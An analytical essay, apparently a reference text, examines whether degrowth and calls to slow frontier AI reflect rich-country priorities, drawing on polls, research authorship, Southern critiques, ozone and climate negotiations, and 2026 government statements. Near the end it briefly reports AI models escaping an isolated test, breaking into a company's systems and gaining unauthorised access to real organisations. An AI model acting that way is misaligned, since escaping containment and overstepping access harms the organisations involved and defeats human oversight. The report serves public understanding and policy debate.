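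GlobeScan discusses the results mainly in terms of jobs and economic opportunity, and a 22-year-old in Nairobi may well have been thinking of dangers to those. The figures contradict the belief that only rich countries worry about AI, but they don't clearly show whether respondents were worried about catastrophe. Generation Z is also younger than the general population, and respondents in Kenya had to be online to take part.

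### When a question names a cost

Fewer people support slowing AI when they must give something up. In Britain, 73 percent agreed in 2023 that research needed a break. A year later, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked British adults to choose between two priorities. Of these adults, 43 percent chose responsible development, even if countries such as China took the lead, and 39 percent chose staying at the technological frontier. A ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one. The two surveys differ in method and date, so the mention of a trade-off cannot explain the whole drop, but people clearly found it easy to agree to an open-ended "break".

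Politico's 2026 poll, taken after a month of prominent warnings, also presented both sides of the choice. In all six countries, more people said that AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks (45 to 51 percent) than wanted more powerful models for the benefits they could bring (31 to 40 percent). Among Donald Trump's voters, 44 percent favored slowing down and 40 percent favored keeping pace with other countries despite added risk.

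Neither poll included a poorer country, where a delay might do more harm. A fair poll would ask about a specific delay, such as waiting three more years for a better AI medical assistant at the local clinic, and describe the danger the delay was meant to reduce. Leaving out either the delay or the danger would bias the answers.

Such a test should also include the poorest countries. Pew, GlobeScan, Public First, Ipsos for AXA and The Elders did not poll in any country that the World Bank classes as low-income, so their results include no one in Ethiopia or Malawi. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of published polling, cautions against generalising its findings. The few lower-income countries that the polls do cover, chiefly India, Nigeria and Kenya, are large markets that pollsters can reach, and they may not resemble their poorer neighbours.

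Most Nigerians in the 2023 online survey agreed that AI research needed a break. In Public First's 2026 poll of 15 countries, Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society. No international poll appears to have included a question about how many years of AI's expected benefits Nigerians would give up for a break.

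## Who writes, organises and signs

Critics who call degrowth and caution about AI affluent positions usually mean the people who write, organise and sign. Few poll respondents write papers on degrowth or sign open letters about AI. There are good records of where degrowth researchers work.

### Where degrowth researchers work

In *Degrowth*, Weiss and Cattaneo (2017) reviewed 91 English-language journal articles from 2006 to 2015 with "degrowth" or "de-growth" in the title. Most came from Europe. Only two had authors at institutions in emerging or low-income countries, and the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar wrote one of them.

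Spain had the most authors by a clear margin, ahead of richer countries such as Germany and the United States. Weiss and Cattaneo link this to a hypothesis that conditions in Mediterranean Europe, on the edge of the capitalist core, suit degrowth. A simpler explanation is that a few enthusiastic professors can put a country at the top of such a short list. Cattaneo's university, the Autonomous University of Barcelona, has long been a centre of degrowth research.

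In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh (2024) added "postgrowth" to the search terms and included 561 studies published up to February 2023. The studies came from researchers in 60 countries, compared with about two dozen in the earlier review, although a sample six times as large would probably have covered more countries anyway. The United Kingdom, Spain and Germany were far ahead of the rest.

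These totals include opponents of degrowth. About a fifth of the articles that Weiss and Cattaneo reviewed were sceptical of it or rejected it. Van den Bergh, who prefers a-growth, also works at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, so his critical papers add to Spain's total. He and Savin conclude that almost 90 percent of the studies they reviewed offer opinion rather than analysis.

Both reviews covered only work in English, as did Engler, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) in *15 years of degrowth research*. They note that the French debate about *décroissance* is older than the English one, and they trace the word to 1973, some three decades earlier than Parrique does. The reviews may have missed more work because of vocabulary than because of language. Savin and van den Bergh discarded only 39 publications for being in another language, but their search would have missed a Bolivian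 economist who criticised growth without using the word "degrowth".

Authorship is similarly concentrated in a neighbouring field. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) examines a research community that studies computing within ecological limits and often questions economic growth. Only four of the 20 countries with the most papers were not WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and none of those four had produced a paper in recent years. In 2025, phrases such as "Global South" continued to grow more common in the papers, while mentions of specific non-WEIRD countries fell.

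### What to compare the counts with

These counts fit the location statement, but they need a baseline. Hunger is a useful one because few people would call concern about it a luxury. Yet *Geodiversity of Research* (2023) reports that researchers in the countries with the most hunger are twenty times less likely to publish on it than researchers in wealthy countries. Differences in university funding and access to journals can explain much of that gap, even if people in both groups of countries care equally about hunger.

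A closer baseline would be the wider field that degrowth belongs to. Suppose, with invented figures, that lower-income countries produced 5 percent of all articles on environmental economics and 2 percent of those on degrowth. Their share of degrowth articles would then be less than half their share of the field. If they also produced only 2 percent of environmental economics articles, their low share of degrowth articles would need no explanation specific to degrowth.

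Surveying a single profession largely avoids the problem. King, Savin and Drews (2023), in *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, ran the survey in which 73 percent of respondents favoured degrowth or a-growth. They found widespread doubt about green growth in high-income countries and took this as support for the idea that environmental goals take priority over growth as national income rises. According to The Conversation's *Idea of green growth losing traction among climate policy researchers*, a-growth was more popular than degrowth, and more than half of the researchers outside the OECD leaned towards green growth.

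This survey is better evidence for the affluence claim than any count of affiliations, because all its respondents had published on climate policy. But the pattern does not hold among rich countries. ESCP Business School's *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* reports that North American researchers were less likely to hold degrowth positions than those in other OECD countries, most of which are poorer than the United States. European academic or political life probably matters as well as income.

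### Critics of growth in poorer countries

People in poorer countries have criticised growth for decades under other names. *Buen vivir*, Spanish for "living well", draws on *sumak kawsay*, an idea from indigenous peoples of the Andes that Ecuador wrote into its constitution in 2008. Lang explains that *sumak kawsay* rejects endless expansion and unlimited wants, and requires people to keep correcting inequality because it threatens community life. Like degrowth, it includes the idea that a free community sets limits for itself.

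Most degrowth advocates accept that poor countries need to grow, but Escobar's "post-development" rejects the goal of catching up with rich countries. He argues that after the Second World War, Western experts and institutions taught people in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America to see their countries as underdeveloped, which made catching up seem the only sensible goal. The Indian environmentalist Ashish Kothari proposes "ecological swaraj", after Gandhi's word for self-rule, in which local communities would run their own affairs and economies within ecological limits.

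The Spanish economist Joan Martínez-Alier uses the phrase "environmentalism of the poor" for campaigns by people whose livelihoods depend directly on nature. A fishing village that opposes a mine upstream is defending its food and income. Wealth could weaken this concern, since a salaried family's income depends less on clean water. Inglehart's later view, that people in poor countries care about the environment because of the pollution around them, is much the same.

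These traditions show that criticism of growth can arise without affluence. They are much weaker evidence of how many people in poorer countries agree with it, because a handful of intellectuals and movements can start a tradition. A government can also endorse such criticism without turning away from growth. Lang recalls that left-leaning Latin American governments promised between 2000 and 2015 to end their dependence on extracting raw materials, but then competed with one another to export them to China and other large economies.

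People who sympathise with these ideas rarely like the word "degrowth". In *Not So Natural an Alliance?*, Beatriz Rodríguez-Labajos and colleagues (2019) examined relations between degrowth and environmental justice groups, which fight projects such as mines and dams that harm local people. They concluded that the term does not appeal to people or match their demands in parts of Africa and Latin America, or in poor and marginalised communities in rich countries. The finding about rich countries supports the claim that degrowth reflects the priorities of the affluent, because it suggests a class divide within those countries too. Lang adds that many people in the South still see themselves largely through the idea of being underdeveloped. Someone who grew up hearing that their country is behind may take "degrowth" as advice not to catch up.

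### Is degrowth anti-colonial?

Jason Hickel argues that degrowth would help undo colonial relations. In his view, rich economies rely on cheap materials and labour from poorer ones to grow. If rich countries used less of both, poorer countries could devote their land, minerals and workers to needs they define for themselves. If he is right, people in Ecuador or Kenya would have their own reasons to demand degrowth in Europe, even if its European supporters were affluent.

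Lang strongly agrees with the aim but doubts that lower consumption in the North would achieve it. Latin American countries earn much less for the raw materials they export than they pay for the processed goods they import. Debts, credit ratings, patents and trade rules also leave their governments little room for independent policy. All of this would remain if Europeans simply bought less copper, and some exporters might fall into a severe recession. Lang therefore wants degrowth advocates to join Southern movements in changing the rules.

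Lang still sees degrowth as a possible ally because it is one of the few Northern movements that question green growth. Under green growth, poorer regions supply minerals for renewable energy, host projects that offset other countries' emissions, receive electronic waste and buy expensive new technology from the North.

*Degrowth and the Global South* (2023), a review of the research, supports part of Lang's complaint. It concludes that most of the literature focuses on what degrowth and Southern ideas have in common and pays too little attention to economic dependence, which is both a reason for degrowth and a potential obstacle to it.

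The exchange also shows that affiliations are a poor guide to where people come from. Hickel, who defends degrowth's anti-colonial credentials, grew up in Eswatini and works in Barcelona. Lang, the critic, is German and works in Quito. Classifying them by workplace would make Hickel Spanish and Lang Ecuadorian.

### Who signs calls for AI caution

Much of the activity around AI caution consists of open letters, and the people who sign them are a poor sample of supporters. Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 worked for an AI company, so the list largely reflects where the industry is based. Other letters go to people the organisers know or whose names will attract attention.

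*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) announced a broader appeal, in which more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and The Future Society, a nonprofit whose staff work around the world.

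The announcement names 18 signatories. By this reference's count, four work in or have represented countries outside the high-income group: the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, the computer scientist Andrew Yao in China and the Turkish diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü. Of those four countries, only the Philippines was then lower-middle-income. None of the 18 represents an African country or India. Campaigners choose famous names for an announcement, and people at rich universities win most Nobel prizes in science and economics, so the full list may be more or less varied than these 18.

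A signature is also weak evidence of why a person is worried. The appeal covers engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI, but also disinformation and human rights abuses. Ressa could have signed because of the harm disinformation has already done in the Philippines, whatever she thinks about extinction.

### Pessimism as a privilege

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, makes the luxury argument about technology most directly. *The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) contrasts Western despair about digital technology with the hopes of young people in the Global South, whom cheap phones and data plans have given a little more freedom. In Ahram Online's *'Fear is a privilege'*, Arora says that many people in Western societies think about what they might lose, while people in the South still think about what they might gain. Her book challenges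 environmentalists in a similar way. Rockefeller Foundation's *From Pessimism to Promise* lists degrowth among the "sacred ideas" that it disputes.

Arora's best examples are of people who would have no help at all without AI. In D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, she describes Afghan women who use chatbots to learn and for company because the Taliban have shut them out of schools and public places. Elsewhere, children use AI for help with homework when their parents can neither help them nor pay a tutor. Arora accepts that AI makes mistakes, but argues that unreliable help is better than none.

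These people all use AI that already exists, so the examples are evidence against restricting access but only weak evidence against AI caution. They would be stronger evidence against caution if later models were likely to help the same people much more. Arora also wants safeguards for children and action against deepfake abuse, and she objects to the concentration of power in a few companies. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester takes up her case for hope but stresses that digital systems can have life-and-death consequences for vulnerable people.

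In an April opinion piece for the South China Morning Post, Muhammad Faizan Fakhar (2026), a researcher at a think tank in Islamabad, seems to make the same argument. He wrote that a "botlash", meaning a backlash against AI like the one in the West, would be too damaging for the Global South. A backlash follows heavy use of a technology, he says, and most poorer countries have not reached that stage. About 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 52 percent in South Asia and 38 percent in Africa. He does not argue that poorer people value safety less.

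Faizan Fakhar criticises governments that treat AI as a magical cure for corruption and weak public services, and warns that their countries could become testing grounds for foreign products. He wants them to create independent oversight bodies and invest in digital skills and research. If his explanation is right, wariness will spread as more people use AI, and richer countries are warier mainly because they adopted it earlier.

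### The case for caution from the South

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue, contrary to the luxury argument, that poorer countries have more reason to worry because they are less able to absorb the damage. They define highly capable AI as AI that would match or surpass people at economically valuable mental work and pursue long-term goals with little supervision.

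They describe six dangers:

- **Lost work:** many poorer countries have developed by selling cheap labour, and companies in rich countries could bring that work home and automate it.
- **War:** AI could make armed conflicts larger, more frequent and more severe, and Africa already had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020.
- **Dictatorship:** AI would make surveillance and censorship easier in countries where corrupt courts give citizens little chance of challenging them.
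- **Manipulation:** systems that know a great deal about their users could influence people who trust them too readily.
- **Cultural subordination:** developers train models mostly on Western material, and businesses and governments everywhere might come to depend on them.
- **Mass death:** a system with goals its developers did not intend could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone.

All of these except mass death threaten countries unequally. A country with independent courts and generous unemployment benefits would suffer less from most of them, so the need for caution should fall as countries get richer, which is the opposite of what the affluence claim implies. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because courts and benefits would not protect people from it. Abungu and his co-authors say that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations in many Southern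 traditions, but they support this with only one example, from southern Africa.

Arora and Abungu et al. draw opposite conclusions from the same polls. Arora sees the optimism of people in poorer countries as a sensible response to what technology has done for them, while Abungu and his co-authors see it as a weakness that a manipulative system could exploit. They cite a survey in which Brazilians trusted AI considerably more than they understood it. Part of their case rests on research linking less education to belief in misinformation, but that link may not hold for manipulation by AI. Optimistic people might also be the most experienced users and therefore harder to fool. A study of how well people with different levels of trust detect manipulation would help settle the matter.

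Abungu and his co-authors want Southern governments to act while companies are still developing frontier AI systems, because domestic defences may fail later. Users could get around a national ban with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the relevant data centres might be abroad. As of late 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how its society used AI. They recommend expert study groups on the most capable systems and coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. They do not call for a pause, so their paper is clearer evidence of a Southern interest in shaping frontier AI than in slowing it.

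Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) argue in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* that poorer countries don't have to choose between safety and development, and that many safety and security measures are conditions for lasting benefits. Their cases range from nuclear safety to mobile banking. In mobile banking, protection against fraud can increase adoption, because a market trader who expects thieves to empty a phone account will go on using cash.

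The analogy works well for testing and security rules, which can give people confidence in a product they might use, but less well for a long halt, which would keep the product from them. Perlo works at the French Center for AI Safety, an organiser of the red lines appeal, so he has a professional interest in showing that safety and development go together.

### Present harms or extinction

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the concern about extinction reflects Northern priorities. Singh and Vale make this argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, part of a lexicon published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They describe autonomous weapons that rich countries develop and use in the Middle East and Africa, call-centre workers in places like the Philippines who could lose their livelihoods to chatbots, and pollution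 from mining and electronic waste.

They mainly argue that the severity of a disaster depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the hazard itself. Losing a job may be a setback for someone in Norway but threaten the survival of a family without savings or state support. They also argue that sudden, dramatic dangers attract more research money and attention than slow ones. In their view, a future of ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South would be a deeply flawed outcome even if humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence.

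Singh and Vale use "existential" more broadly than usual. The harms they describe could destroy communities, but few threaten humanity as a whole, so the comparison depends on how to weigh certain or likely harm to some people now against the possible loss of all humanity. Their complaint about money is stronger if both problems draw on the same funds. But requiring tests of military AI might address both.

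Abungu and his co-authors worry about many of the same things, including war and lost jobs, but argue that general concern about AI is not enough and that governments must prepare for far more capable systems. Singh and Vale consider talk of a distant apocalypse a distraction. Neither view gives Southern governments a reason to want frontier AI sooner, so a country could reject the argument that AI might cause extinction and still favour tighter control.

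Most people on both sides of this argument work in rich countries. Arora is in Utrecht. Singh was a doctoral student at Edinburgh, Vale at Leiden, and Abungu, who is Kenyan, at Cambridge. The Canadian think tank that published Abungu's paper has received money from Canada's government. Anyone who discounts AI caution because its proponents work in rich countries would have to discount Arora's argument too. The exceptions include Fakhar, who is in Islamabad, and Raqda Sayidali, one of Abungu's co-authors, who was an undergraduate at Strathmore University in Nairobi. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, describes discussion of AI's risks as underdeveloped in much of the Global South.

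## How poorer countries answered earlier calls for limits

Since the early 1970s, people and governments in rich countries have called for limits on economic growth, greenhouse gases and ozone-destroying chemicals. Poorer countries' reactions offer some guide to how they might respond to calls for degrowth and caution about AI.

### *The Limits to Growth* and Stockholm

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented the results of World3, a computer model that Dennis Meadows and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about humanity's long-term prospects. The model tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. The team assumed that population and industry tend to grow exponentially on a planet with finite land, minerals and capacity to absorb waste. If growth continued as before, the simulated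 economy ran short of resources and collapsed during the twenty-first century. When the team assumed larger mineral reserves, pollution caused the collapse instead. Because World3 treated the world as a single unit, it could not show which countries were using the resources or which ought to stop.

People in poorer countries had misgivings before the book appeared. According to a United Nations paper for the 1972 Stockholm conference on the human environment, many people in developing countries doubted whether the new concern about the environment was relevant to their urgent priorities. In June 1971 the conference's secretary-general therefore brought 27 experts to Founex, near Geneva, among them the economists Samir Amin, Mahbub ul Haq and Jan Tinbergen. A Sri Lankan magazine later reprinted their work in full as the *Fournex Report on Development & Environment*.

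The panel accepted that pollution had become a serious hazard and that some of its dangers threatened the whole world. But it argued that the worst environmental problems of poor countries were dirty water, bad housing, disease and hunger, and that development was the cure. It feared that rich countries might block imports that failed new environmental standards, divert aid money to their own slums, or delay dams in poor countries by applying rules meant for rich ones. Cleaner equipment might also cost 5 to 20 percent more, according to estimates the panel called vague. The panel asked for additional money to cover such costs, though it thought a special fund premature, and it wanted each developing country to set its own standards.

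India's prime minister made a similar case at Stockholm on 14 June 1972. In *Aren't poverty and need the greatest polluters?*, Gandhi (1972) said that people living around forests would keep poaching and stripping the vegetation until they had work and money. According to The Wire Science, she added the question in the title only days before the speech.

Gandhi said that the environmental crisis would affect everyone. She criticised the model of growth that India had copied from richer countries, because it seemed to have increased people's wants more than their enjoyment. But she complained that a small part of humanity consumed most of the world's minerals and fuels, that environmental rules might become a new burden on weaker countries' trade, and that a few companies might profit from the fight against pollution. She wanted scientists to share their findings with all nations, free of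 patents. She also recalled young people in remote north-eastern India who protested that they were being kept as museum pieces while the rest of the country modernised, and suggested that poor nations could say the same to rich ones.

### The Bariloche model

Latin Americans who had discussed World3 at a Club of Rome meeting in Rio de Janeiro decided to build their own model at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina. *Catastrophe or New Society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976) argued that the main obstacles to a decent life for everyone were social and political, above all the unequal distribution of power between and within nations. It reviewed minerals, energy and pollution separately and found no absolute physical limit for the foreseeable future.

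Their model started from the goal that everyone should have adequate food, housing, education and health, and tested whether each region could reach it mainly with its own resources. The regions were the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each year the model divided labour and capital among food, housing, education, capital goods and everything else in whatever way gave the longest life expectancy at birth. Birth rates depended on living conditions, so population growth slowed as people became better fed, housed and educated.

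The team also held growth in the developed countries to between 1 and 2 percent per person a year. They called this a political decision, because those economies could have grown much faster. Four years after *The Limits to Growth*, its Latin American critics were thus proposing that rich countries grow more slowly, though not that their economies shrink.

The table gives the year in which each region would satisfy its people's basic needs, if reforms began in 1980.

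| Assumption | Latin America | Africa | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to basic goods | 1992 | 2008 | Not reached, because food runs short |
| The same, with higher crop yields in Asia | – | – | 2020 |
| Incomes stay as unequal as in the 1960s | 2043 | 2046 | – |
| Technical progress stops by 2000 | Reached, but later | Not reached | Not reached |

Income distribution mattered far more than aid. Keeping incomes as unequal as they were would have delayed meeting basic needs by 38 years in Africa and about 50 in Latin America. If rich countries had given 2 percent of their output to Africa and Asia, those regions would have met basic needs other than housing no sooner.

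An end to technical progress hurt the poorest regions most. The developed countries still met their people's basic needs on time, while the economies of Africa and Asia collapsed. Poorer countries could take that result as a reason to fear a general halt to new technology, but it has little bearing on a halt to one kind of technology.

The model is weaker evidence against physical limits than its conclusions suggest. Herrera and colleagues assumed that every region would adopt egalitarian policies, without examining how that might happen. Even with those policies, Asia ran out of spare farmland by 2010 in the main run, and higher yields only postponed the shortage until after 2060. The collapse projected by World3 also depended on that model's assumptions, so neither model could settle the argument.

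### Survival and luxury emissions

When climate change became a matter for diplomacy, a study by the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, held India and China partly responsible. In *Global warming in an unequal world*, Agarwal and Narain (1991), two researchers at the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, called this "environmental colonialism".

Part of the dispute was over how to compare countries' emissions when oceans, soils and forests absorb some of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The institute credited each country with a share of that absorption in proportion to what it emitted. Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide the credit equally among people. If two countries had the same population and nature absorbed 50 units, their method would credit each country with 25, while the institute's would give more to the larger emitter.

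| | Emissions | Excess if credit follows emissions | Excess if credit follows population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Poor country | 20 | 10 | None, with 5 to spare |

The poor country is responsible for a fifth of the problem under the first method and none of it under the second. Agarwal and Narain proposed a worldwide system of tradeable permits, under which the poor country could sell its spare 5 units to the rich one. They were therefore arguing for a global limit on emissions, but with the costs divided differently.

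Poorer countries also objected to treating all emissions alike. A subsistence farmer's rice field emits methane to produce food, while much of the carbon dioxide from a rich family's cars is emitted for comfort. Planet Politics' *Resisting the cynical politics of climate negotiations* calls the first survival emissions and the second luxury emissions, and asks which Indians the country's negotiators represent. More than a quarter of Indians live with food insecurity and unsafe sanitation, but the national average hides the luxury emissions of wealthy Indians.

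In 1992 governments wrote a version of this reasoning into the UN climate convention as "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, every country has a duty to act, but developed countries should take the lead. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the UN climate talks in November 2026, repeats the principle.

Governments agreed on the principle but not on who should pay. Rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. UNFCCC (2025) reports that governments still disagree about whether rich countries had met this goal even by 2022, and that the delay and the lack of an agreed definition of climate finance have damaged trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*, describes board members of the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in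 developing countries, arguing over rich countries' calls for more governments to contribute.

### How India and China joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Developing countries that used little of them per person got ten extra years to comply. India and China, both low-income countries at the time, stayed out.

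Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, traces India and China's refusal to join the protocol mainly to cost and fairness. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of the CFCs. India and China wanted those countries to pay the whole extra cost of switching away from CFCs, but the protocol offered little more than a promise of help. A Chinese environmental official said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because it had the most people, but would keep making the chemicals because the demand for modernisation was so strong.

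India also feared depending on foreign companies for CFC substitutes that its own firms could not make. It had a commercial interest too. According to Down To Earth's *The phase continues*, four Indian companies made and exported CFCs, while the protocol was based on the assumption that developing countries would buy theirs from multinationals in the industrialised world.

The other members could not ignore them. Between them the two countries had over a third of the world's people and fast-growing demand for refrigerators. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the UN Environment Programme's record of a meeting in London that June, sets out the bargain:

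- **Money:** richer members would provide $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and up to $80 million more as other countries joined.
- **Control:** seven developing and seven other countries would run the fund, and any vote needed a majority of both groups.
- **Technology:** members would take "every practicable step" to transfer safe substitutes on fair terms.
- **Release:** a developing country that could not comply because the money or technology had not arrived could say so, and would face no proceedings until members had considered its case.

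India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. The Indian and Chinese delegations promised to recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Countries outside the protocol also faced trade bans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them from 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Pfluger concludes that the money, the technology and the threat of these bans together changed both governments' minds, so the case does not show that money alone would have been enough.

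A country's potential losses under the Montreal Protocol predicted its position better than its income did. Some poor countries joined without waiting for a fund. UNEP lists Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia among the existing members in June 1990. Some of them may have expected help to follow, and none had a CFC industry like India's or China's to lose. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, all far richer than India, had still not joined.

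The bargain has largely held. By the time developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, the fund had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. A 2016 amendment extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that developing countries' use of hydrofluorocarbons began falling in 2023, a year before the world total.

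The money is now less certain. In 2023 members agreed on almost $1 billion for three years, the largest sum yet, as IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. Technical advisers had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

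Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the arrangement. Companies developed substitutes fairly quickly, the switch cost little, and most people didn't know or care which chemicals their refrigerators used. Under degrowth or a halt to frontier AI, people would have to go without something rather than switch to a substitute.

### Who disputed the danger

In these negotiations, governments argued much more about who should pay and who should decide than about whether the danger was real. UNEP records general agreement in London that the ozone layer was in danger. On climate, GZERO Media's *Climate justice* says developing countries resist giving up fossil fuels because they did not cause the problem, not because they doubt it. *Climate Justice in India* puts India's share of accumulated emissions at under 3 percent and notes that India is among the countries most vulnerable to the effects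 of climate change.

India and China gave up CFCs once others had agreed to cover the extra cost. This is evidence against the forecast that poorer countries will simply refuse limits. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that only rich societies can afford caution, because it doesn't show how much India and China would have paid themselves. A government that hopes for compensation also has little reason to dispute the danger in public, whatever its officials believe.

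The Bariloche model does not fit the pattern well, because it disputed the danger. However, it was the work of researchers, not of a government with a vote.

Genetically modified crops are a harder case. In 2002, when more than two million Zambians needed food aid, their government refused donated American maize because some of it was genetically modified. It sent scientists abroad to investigate and kept the ban after they judged the evidence of safety insufficient. Americans had been eating such maize for years, so a very poor country was more cautious than a very rich one, and they disagreed about whether the danger was real. Europe's stricter rules had some influence because Zambia feared losing exports there, but trade explains that influence better than affluence does.

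A treaty that governments adopted in Stockholm in 2001 restricts the insecticide DDT because it persists in the environment and builds up in animals, but allows countries to spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Countries with malaria could accept everything scientists said about the harm and still need this exemption, because a ban risked more deaths from the disease. Money from abroad would have protected people only if it paid for something that worked as well as DDT.

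## What governments have said and done about slowing AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). By mid-September the heads of both companies wanted AI development to slow down. Governments of rich and poor countries then responded to the same news within a few weeks, so their reactions are unusually easy to compare.

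### The call for control of frontier AI

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission.

The President of Finland published a text containing three requests. Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

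These requests are a mild form of AI caution. A model that passed its tests could go on sale, so a leader could sign the call and still oppose a pause. Støre did say that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stubb was less keen on slowing down. In the Norwegian version of his statement, quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), he lists competing, cooperating and slowing development as three options and prefers cooperation.

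The table sorts the 20 countries by the World Bank's income groups.

| Income group | Signatories at launch | Number |
|---|---|---|
| High | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | 15 |
| Upper-middle | Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | 4 |
| Lower-middle | Kenya | 1 |
| Low | None | 0 |

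High-income countries make up three-quarters of the signatories but only about two-fifths of the economies on the World Bank's list, which on its face supports the claim that caution about AI reflects the priorities of affluent countries. The World Bank's July 2026 reclassification does not change the number of high-income signatories, because none of the six economies it moved up had signed.

But the list also reflects whom the organisers knew. Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI five days before the launch, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Six of the 20 countries are Nordic or Baltic, including Norway and Finland themselves. Of the other 14, nine (64 percent) are high-income. Most countries, including most rich ones, did not sign. A country may be absent because its government refused, wanted more time, or was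 never asked.

The call remained open, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. A follow-up in November attracted only rich countries. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, as signatories to a shared framework for evaluating frontier models. All of these countries except France had also signed in September. The November list is weaker evidence than it looks that caution about AI is a priority of affluent countries, because five countries drawn at random from the September list would all be high-income about one time in five.

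The September signatories wanted to strengthen oversight without widening gaps in access to AI's benefits. The request for scientific capacity in every region makes that aim somewhat more concrete, but the text includes no funding or deadline, unlike the 1990 ozone agreement. Kenya's president may have signed because of the wording on access, because he fears losing control of AI, or because signing required almost nothing of Kenya.

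### What leaders said at the United Nations

Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN General Assembly that week, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven of these governments. The table shows ten of them and the United States.

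| Government | Income group | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Low | Poorer countries should help write the rules and get support to build capacity |
| Bangladesh | Lower-middle | Developing countries need technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| India | Lower-middle | Each nation has a right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Fear of AI should not decide Nigeria's technological future |
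| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Pacing deserves serious attention but must not restrict access |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | Governments should not regulate pre-emptively |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | The UN should adopt a convention on AI |
| Barbados | High | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| South Korea | High | A global AI hub should keep any country from being excluded |
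| United States | High | Concern about AI risk is a "hoax" |

Of the five lower-income governments, only Nigeria's objected to putting risk first. In his speech, its vice president still acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but he contrasted this with what AI could do for health care, education and farming.

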